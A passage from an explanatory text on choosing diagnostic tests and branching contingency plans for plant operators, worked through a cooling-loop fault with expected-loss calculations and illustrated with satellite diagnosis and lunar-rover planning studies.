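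Disconnecting the cooling loop's level sensor has a similar effect, because the operator can no longer compare the level with the pressure.

### How much a test disturbs the plant

Some tests leave the plant alone and others are close to being repairs. For the cooling loop, they might rank like this, from least to most disturbing:

| Type of test | In the cooling loop | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
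| Read another sensor | Compare the level with the pressure | The second sensor may share a fault with the first |
| Send someone to look | A colleague reads the glass gauge and checks the floor | Takes four minutes and may put the colleague near a hazard |
| Make a small, reversible change | Add a measured amount of coolant and see whether the level reading rises as expected | A sensor that is drifting may still respond |
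| Make a large change | Close the valves for a minute and see whether the reading stops falling | A healthy loop loses its cooling |

Operators should generally start near the top of the ranking, but it is based only on how much each action disturbs the plant. A quick pressure check is no use if the gauge is unreliable, and the visit to the tank doesn't disturb the plant but may take too long.

A test can also affect the rest of the plan. Draper and colleagues describe a second way to inspect the part, a flash photograph, which detects blemishes perfectly but drains the battery and lights up the room. Their planner records what each action changes separately from what it reveals, so that it can account for both.

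### What a test is worth

The value of a test is how much its result would reduce the average loss, assuming the operator makes the best choice both with and without it. The operator should run the test if this value is greater than the loss from running it, including any loss from the delay.

In the cooling loop, the chance of a leak is 70 percent. Without a test, the best order starts with the sensor plan and has an average loss of 3.1 units. Suppose checking the pressure adds 1 unit of loss. If the check were always right, the operator would always start with the correct plan and lose 1 unit, not counting the check. That is 2.1 units less than without the test, and including the check brings the total loss to 2.0 units.

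Now suppose that the check is right 90 percent of the time, whichever cause is present. The pressure appears to fall in 90 percent of leaks and 10 percent of sensor failures. If it appears to fall, the chance of a leak becomes

(0.9 × 0.7) / [(0.9 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.3)] = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 95%

If it appears steady, the chance of a leak becomes

(0.1 × 0.7) / [(0.1 × 0.7) + (0.9 × 0.3)] = 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 21%

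Isolation should go first only when the chance of a leak is above 87.5 percent, so the two results lead to different plans.

| Pressure | Chance of this result | Chance of a leak afterward | Plan to try first | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears to fall | 66% | 95% | Isolate the loop | 1.95 |
| Appears steady | 34% | 21% | Take the level sensor out of service | 1.62 |

The average loss across both results is (0.66 × 1.95) + (0.34 × 1.62), or about 1.84. The check itself adds 1 unit, for a total of 2.84, which is slightly better than the 3.1 expected without it. The check is worth 3.1 − 1.84 = 1.26 units, so the operator should skip it if it adds more than that.

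The check's value falls quickly as it becomes less accurate. If it is right a fraction a of the time, its value is 8.4 × (a − 0.75) for any a above 0.75. At 75 percent or a little less, it is worth nothing, because even an apparent fall in pressure would leave the chance of a leak too low to justify isolating first, so the operator would start with the sensor plan whatever the gauge showed. If making the check takes away 1 unit of value, it has to be right at least about 87 percent of the time to be worthwhile.

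An operator can use the same method to decide when to stop testing. After an apparent fall in pressure, a second, perfectly accurate test would cut the average loss by 0.95, from 1.95 to 1. After a steady reading, it would cut the average loss by 0.62. If running the second test also adds 1 unit of loss, the operator should act on the first result in both cases, because the test would add more loss than it removes.

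These figures hold only if an operator who wrongly disconnects the sensor soon notices the mistake. If the operator relies on flow and temperature to notice it, and these look normal in 90 percent of leaks, the best choice without a test is to isolate first, with an average loss of 7.3 units. Checking the pressure first reduces the average loss by 2.56 units, to 4.74, which is about twice the earlier reduction. Testing first helps most when a wrong plan would be hard to recognize afterward.

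The loss from delay can jump suddenly. The operator has to start isolating a leaking loop by minute 8. Checking the pressure between minutes 2 and 3 may add almost nothing to the loss, but a test that ends at minute 9 makes isolation late whenever there is a leak. If the probability of a leak is 0.7 and late isolation raises the loss from 1 unit to 50, the delay alone adds 0.7 × 49, or about 34 units, to the average loss.

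### Plans that branch on what the operator finds

The pressure check and its two outcomes form a short plan: "Read the pressure. If it is falling, isolate the loop. If it is steady, take the level sensor out of service." This is a contingent plan, one whose later steps depend on earlier observations. The operator commits to what each result means before seeing it, which makes an awkward reading harder to explain away.

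In Draper and colleagues' version, each step is labeled with the results that must have occurred for it to apply. The robot skips any step whose label doesn't match what it has observed. A step with no label, such as notifying the supervisor, applies in every case.

Each branch of a plan has to be consistent with the outcome it is meant for. *Planning for Contingencies* describes a planner called Cassandra, which adds branches when its plan depends on something uncertain. Cassandra must then make sure that no step in the branch for one outcome relies on a different outcome. In the cooling loop, the branch for a failed level sensor can't include "wait until the level reading recovers."

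Software can find a good branching plan by searching a tree of choices and observations, working backward from the ends. At each choice, it takes the option with the lowest average loss. The plant determines the result of each observation, so the software needs a continuation for every possible result and averages their losses by probability. For the cooling loop, it would compare isolating first (1.95) with the sensor plan first (3.86) after an apparent fall in pressure, and make the same comparison after a steady reading. It would then average the lower loss for each reading by probability to get 1.84, add 1 for the test, and compare the total of 2.84 with the 3.1 for acting without a test.

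The tree grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no observations can lead to 1,024 combinations of results, even if their order is fixed. Many planners therefore work out only part of the tree at a time. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2012) describes SDR, a planner that solves a simpler version of the problem without the uncertainty, follows the resulting plan as long as this is safe, then plans again. *Partially observable online contingent planning using landmark heuristics* (Maliah, Brafman and colleagues) concentrates on choosing the next useful observation. *Computing contingent plans using online replanning* (Komarnitsky and Shani) proposes running such a planner repeatedly to build the whole tree.

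A machine can follow a partial plan and replan as needed, but an operator who has to approve the plan should at least see its next branch. Otherwise, a plan based on a single guess may look as certain as one based on evidence. Stating the guess may also help. Calvo and Baier note in *Assumption-Based Planning with Sensing via Contingent Planning* that allowing commonsense assumptions in a plan can make it simpler and easier to communicate.

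Shortcuts in planning can also make a planner overlook useful tests. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2024) examines rules of thumb for estimating how far a planner is from its goal, several of which ignore actions that only observe. The planner still accounts for the value of a test it could run immediately, because it tries every available action, but it gives no value to tests further ahead. If someone had to open a small valve before the pressure gauge would work, such a planner might never suggest reading the gauge.

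Software also needs a rule for judging branches. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) describes a planner for software agents to use when it is unclear whether an earlier action succeeded. The planner ranks options first by the chance of a certified completion, then by progress on approved obligations, and only then by cost. A very high-cost test would therefore rank above a low-cost plan if it raised the chance of certified completion even slightly, whereas the calculation for the cooling loop would rule that test out.

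The same planner handles deadlines by searching in rounds, first one step ahead, then two, and so on. It changes its choice only after comparing all the first actions to the same depth. If time runs out, it uses the choice from the last complete round, or a simple rule if it has completed no useful round. An advisory system that worked this way would be less likely to leave the screen empty.

### Active diagnosis on a satellite

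In active diagnosis, a machine takes actions to find out what is wrong with it. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (Chanthery, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2019) describes a laboratory test of this approach on a satellite data network. Up to six instruments send scientific data through routers to a memory unit. An enormous packet from one instrument can block the network, so that healthy instruments also stop answering the computer's health checks. The computer detects that something is wrong but can't identify which instrument is responsible.

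The remedy is to close the instruments' connections and check whether the network recovers. At present, when the source of a serious fault is unknown, ground staff may have to improvise tests, typically by switching off one piece of equipment at a time. The spacecraft can be out of service for hours or days.

Chanthery and colleagues' software does most of its work in advance. Using a model of the instruments and routers, it labels each fault in each possible state of knowledge as definitely present, definitely absent, possible to settle by further action, or impossible to settle. The software looks for a test plan only if further action can settle at least one fault. It then searches a branching tree for the plan with the lowest total cost, where actions such as closing a connection have a cost and observations have none.

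Knowing that no test will help is useful too. An operator with eight minutes left should not spend four of them on a test that can't distinguish the remaining causes.

Chanthery and colleagues reported two trials. The procedure correctly located a lasting fault in instrument 3, but it wrongly located a brief fault in the same instrument at instrument 1. They attributed the error to limitations of the prototype and too few observable signals on the network. A fault that disappears by itself is hard to locate with any test of this kind, because the network may recover just after the computer has closed a healthy instrument's connection.

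The structure holding the labels also grew quickly, from 304 states for three instruments to 5,344 for four, and the plans could become too long for the satellite's memory. The procedure also interrupted normal operation, and closing a connection can discard data. The computer ran the tests itself, so the trials don't show how well a person would carry out the same plan or interpret its results.

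### When the repair is the test

In some plants, no observation can show which explanation is correct. In the French power network, the operator may have to start restoring power and compare the network's response with what each explanation predicts, so a switching action is part of both the diagnosis and the repair.

If the main breaker opens again during restoration, the cause may be a switch that failed to open. A separate detector shows the switch's actual position and can rule this out, unless the detector is also broken.

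Thiébaux and colleagues considered a two-level design. The upper level keeps a list of possible faults with their probabilities and chooses between gathering more information and beginning a repair. The lower level plans the actions. An existing system, IRS, treated gathering information and restoring a function as the same kind of goal, so it could act before finishing its diagnosis. But it could only replace components, whereas closing one switch in a power network can energize several lines and trip a breaker. The example network had about 2 × 10⁶⁷ possible states, too many to consider every outcome.

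Thiébaux and colleagues kept the two levels in their own prototype and prioritized eventually restoring power over finding the best plan. At the time, a human operator restored power using experience and prepared plans, and the utility was studying how to automate this work.

### Testing only before irreversible steps

If tests take time, a planner could save them for the steps it can't undo. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, using a simulated rover that repairs equipment at an unoccupied Moon base. In one mission, a power unit has failed and the only listed spare doesn't work. Working modules are available in other units, but removing one while its unit is live permanently damages a connector. The rover needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

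A language model proposes the steps, and separate software determines which ones the rover may carry out. The rover can try a reversible step unless one of the step's preconditions is known to be false. It can take an irreversible step only when every precondition is known to be true. If any are uncertain, the software finds the least demanding set of tests that would settle them before their deadlines. It schedules requests to Earth before tests that can wait.

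The software also distinguishes between evidence that a step worked, evidence that it failed, and no clear evidence. If a camera can't see where the rover put an item, the software marks the item's position as unknown again. Neither the inventory nor the language model's claims can change what the software treats as known.

Huang and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones in 27 detailed simulations of each of nine difficult missions, and in thousands of more abstract trials with accurate sensors.

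| Rule | Successful missions | Typical time, relative to the fastest run | Abstract trials with a hazardous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify before every step | 25 of 27 | 1.50 | 0% |
| Verify only before irreversible steps | 25 of 27 | 1.10 | 0% |
| Act unless a precondition is known to be false | 24 of 27 | 1.13 | 7% |

In the main set of abstract trials, 2,033 runs under the least cautious rule included a hazardous action, meaning an irreversible step with a false precondition. In most of these runs, the rover treated the precondition as true without confirming it. It had no evidence about the precondition in 1,405 runs and inconclusive evidence in another 616. A false inventory entry was responsible in only 12.

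When the rover had to verify everything before acting, it got stuck in 319 trials because the contents of its gripper, if any, were unknown. It needed an empty gripper to check whether a shelf was free, but it couldn't put an item down until a shelf was confirmed free. The middle rule let it try to put the item down without that confirmation.

A test can also delay a mission by much more than the time the test itself takes. Reading a label took 5.7 seconds. In one mission, the rover had already picked up its cargo when the separate software required a reading, so it spent about eight minutes putting the item back, reading the label and picking the item up again. A planner that had planned the test earlier would have avoided nearly all of this delay.

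When no permitted sequence can make an irreversible step safe, the software stops and reports the step it can't justify. In one run, the language model proposed asking Earth for permission about 107 seconds too late for a reply to arrive in time. The software stopped the mission at once instead of sending a useless request.

These results concern an autonomous machine in simulation. The simulation paused while the language model generated its output, which took a median of 744 seconds per run under the middle rule, so a real mission could take much longer. Huang and colleagues prove that the rule prevents hazardous actions if the observations that count as conclusive are correct. In their trials, the rule still prevented hazardous actions when up to 2 percent of sensor values had random errors, but hazardous actions appeared in 2 of 1,000 trials at 5 percent and 4 of 1,000 at 10 percent.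 These errors were independent of one another, unlike an error that affects several instruments at once.

Older planners often assumed that the machine could never reach a dead end. Huang and colleagues place their method among recent attempts to relax such assumptions, and cite Ravkaie and Shani's *Contingent planning in domains with unsafe facts* (2026), among other works. They say these extensions deal with dead ends or unsafe facts individually, whereas their own method also covers wrong records, failed actions and tests with deadlines.

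The rule would need to change to suit a control room. For the rover, trying a reversible step on a false assumption only wastes time, but an operator with a leaking cooling loop has little time to waste. Disconnecting the level sensor is reversible, so the rover's rule would allow it on a guess, but after about minute 7 reconnecting it no longer saves the equipment. An advisory system should therefore treat a step as irreversible if the operator may not discover the mistake and undo it before the deadline.

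### Tests that mislead

If the probabilities are right, a test can't have negative value, leaving aside the drawbacks of running it, because the operator can always ignore the result. But a test can do harm when the probabilities are wrong. Suppose that the level and pressure sensors share a power supply. A fault in the supply causes half of all level-sensor failures and also makes the pressure appear to fall. The pressure now appears to fall in 90 percent of leaks and 50 percent of sensor failures. An apparent fall therefore raises the chance of a leak only to about 81 percent, which isn't enough to put isolation first, so the check has no value.

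An operator who still believes the check is right 90 percent of the time will isolate the loop whenever the pressure appears to fall. Their average loss will be 5.36 units, including 1 for the check, compared with 3.1 if they skip the check. Designers should therefore find out what the two sensors have in common before building the comparison into a plan.

Repeating a test may not help if its errors share a cause. Draper and colleagues point out that their robot could do better by inspecting the part more than once. If the errors were independent, two inspections would cut the chance of missing a flawed part from 3 percent to 0.3 percent. But if the first inspection failed because of dirt on the lens, the second would probably fail too.

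Even a perfectly accurate test can also fail to distinguish between two causes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there is a 10 percent chance that the coolant has cooled and contracted, a 63 percent chance of a leak and a 27 percent chance of a failed sensor. Contraction lowers the level in the tank, so the pressure falls just as it would in a leak. A correct reading of falling pressure rules out a failed sensor but still leaves about a 14 percent chance that nothing is leaking. The operator needs a different observation, such as the coolant's temperature, to tell contraction from a leak.

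Tests that disturb the system more can do more harm than good, even if they are always right. A perfect test for the cooling loop is worth 2.1 units. If closing the valves for a minute did 8 units of harm to a healthy loop, the test would do at least 0.3 × 8, or 2.4, units of harm on average, so the operator would do better to act without it.

### What testing does for each failure

When the system has no plan to offer, it may still be able to suggest a useful test. The stricter release check in the long-run example refuses about 6.6 plans per 100 events, most of which are correct. Suppose the system responds to each refusal by suggesting a test that adds 0.5 units of loss, and 80 percent of these tests lead to a correct plan in time. The average loss then falls from about 0.50 to 0.42. The benefit disappears if fewer than a quarter of the tests lead to a correct plan.

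After the operator catches an incorrect plan, a test can keep the next plan from repeating the mistake. The operator who has heard about the wet floor doesn't know whether the water came from the loop or a cleaner's bucket, and checking the pressure reading may settle this before the software diagnoses the fault again. Such a test directly reduces the average loss only slightly, because caught plans cause little of it.

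Testing before acting helps most by preventing the operator from accepting an incorrect plan, but how much it helps depends on the source of the evidence. Suppose that testing before every plan adds 0.1 units of loss per event and prevents two of the four incorrect plans in 100 events. If the test uses the same sensors as the planner and prevents only errors that operators usually catch, the average loss is about 0.61, almost the same as without testing. If it uses an independent source and prevents all the errors with a shared cause, along with some of the others, the average loss falls to about 0.32. A test that repeats the planner's own evidence could also make an operator more confident in an incorrect plan, which would raise the loss above 0.61.

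Sometimes no full plan is justified yet, and no amount of testing will guarantee one. Shtutland, Shmaryahu and colleagues study problems in which a plan can reach its goal from some of the possible starting situations but not from others, in *Unavoidable deadends in deterministic partially observable contingent planning*. In a control room, a branching plan for such a problem should include an action for the operator to take when the goal can't be reached, which will often be a controlled shutdown.

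For the cooling loop, the system could combine a holding action with the test: "Reduce the equipment's heat output and keep the pump running. Read the pressure. If it is falling, isolate the loop. If it is steady, take the level sensor out of service. If the reading is unclear, or you have no result by minute 7, begin a controlled shutdown." The last instruction matters because the test can fail to produce a clear result, and the coolant may be draining while the operator waits for one.
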